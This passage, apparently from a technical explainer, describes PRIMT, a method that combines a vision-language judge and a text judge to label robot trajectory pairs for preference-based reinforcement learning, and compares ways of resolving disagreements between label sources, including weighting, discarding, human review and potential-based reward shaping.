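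PRIMT asks each judge several times with the clips in varying order, and takes the most common answer. A judge's confidence is the average of two numbers: the confidence it states when giving that answer, and the share of its answers that agree. If four of five answers favour clip A with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the result is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. PRIMT then combines the two judges using weighted rules:

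- If they agree and at least one is confident, use their shared answer.
- If they disagree, favour the image judge when it is confident and the clips look different.
- If they disagree, favour the text judge when it is confident and the movements differ in how abruptly they change.
- If both have low confidence, record the pair as undecided.

Conditions can be partly met, and the program finds the label that best satisfies all the rules together. The team tested the idea behind the middle two rules on 200 pairs with expert labels. The image judge was generally more accurate on pairs with larger visual differences, and the text judge on pairs with larger differences in movement.

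When checked against true returns, a larger share of PRIMT's labels were correct and a smaller share were undecided than with RL-VLM-F. Fewer were undecided partly because PRIMT's questions were easier. PRIMT starts with 200 trajectories generated by programs that a language model wrote. Even when these trajectories fail, they usually show a recognisable attempt, which is easier to compare with random movement. Without them, more labels were undecided.

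In a preliminary test with a two-armed robot, the final success rate was 64% with PRIMT, 33% with RL-VLM-F and 78% with true-return labels. Giving both kinds of input to one model in a single query worked poorly across the main tasks. The two judges' errors may still overlap, since GPT-4o served as both judges in the door examples.

The PRIMT team estimates that the method cost about $120 per task on one benchmark, compared with $1,000–2,000 for 20,000 human labels at 5 to 10 cents each. The saving depends heavily on the assumed wage. At the rate Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017, 20,000 labels would cost $144.

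### When sources disagree

Suppose two sources each order 80% of pairs correctly and make mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of pairs, and their shared answer is correct for about 94% of those pairs. On the other 32%, each is right half the time, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which source is right. An engineer can weight the sources, discard the pair or ask a person.

**Weighting** works if one source is known to be better. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the better source is right in 86% of disagreements. These accuracy rates should come from an audit of each kind of behaviour, because a judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Replacing PRIMT's rules with the more confident judge's answer severely reduced performance in both tasks tested.

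**Discarding** disputed pairs keeps accuracy at 94% in the example, but loses a third of the data, probably including most of the close pairs. Discarding labels because they conflict with the learned reward is riskier. *Preference VLM* (2025) tried this with labels from a vision-language model alone. The reward network had learned from the same faulty labels, so the filter amplified their errors and performance was poor.

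**Asking a person** to settle the disputed pairs keeps all the pairs. If the person is right 95% of the time on the 32% in dispute, overall accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) similarly has a pretrained model label most pairs and an oracle label some of those where the model's label doesn't clearly fit the learned reward. The method matched or beat PEBBLE with 50–80% fewer oracle labels. The reduction may be smaller with people, because an oracle can order near-ties that a person can't. *Preference VLM* also uses human answers to adapt the model, which reduced the new human feedback needed on similar tasks by 75%.

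Two sources can also agree on a wrong answer, so reviewing only their disagreements would miss the errors they share. Nie and colleagues had people and GPT-5.6 Sol label events in robot recordings. A third reviewer settled the disagreements, and the team also audited a sample of the cases where both agreed.

If the task has a reliable but sparse reward, such as a sensor that detects success, the engineer can let it overrule the other sources. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps the sparse reward and uses a model's comparisons only to learn a score Φ for each state. The agent receives

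sparse reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Adding the discounted change in a score Φ to the reward doesn't alter which policy is best, so errors in Φ can slow learning but don't change the goal. Agents still learned the task when every label from the model was wrong.
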